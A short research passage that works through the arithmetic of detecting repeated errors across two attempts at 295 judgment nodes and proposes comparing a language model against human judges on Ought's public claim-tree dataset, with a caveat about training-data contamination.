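Repetition of errors is the hardest part to measure in people. Suppose 590 answers consist of two attempts at each of 295 nodes, with an error rate of 5%. If errors occur at random, both attempts will be wrong at fewer than one node on average. If every error repeats, both will be wrong at about 15. The experiment could distinguish these extremes, but intermediate rates of repetition would be hard to tell apart. With a model, the researcher could run each node a hundred times.

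Ought has already published some of the human data needed for this comparison. Its dataset contains the claim trees and the judges' answers, including 1,552 judgments on 207 steps from the 49 full trees. Each judgment comes with a written explanation. A researcher could show the same steps to a model, with reasoning on and off, and check whether it overlooks the same missing evidence as the judges. But the dataset has been public since 2020 and includes the experts' verdicts, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Using reviews written after the model's training would avoid this, but would require new trees and new human judges.
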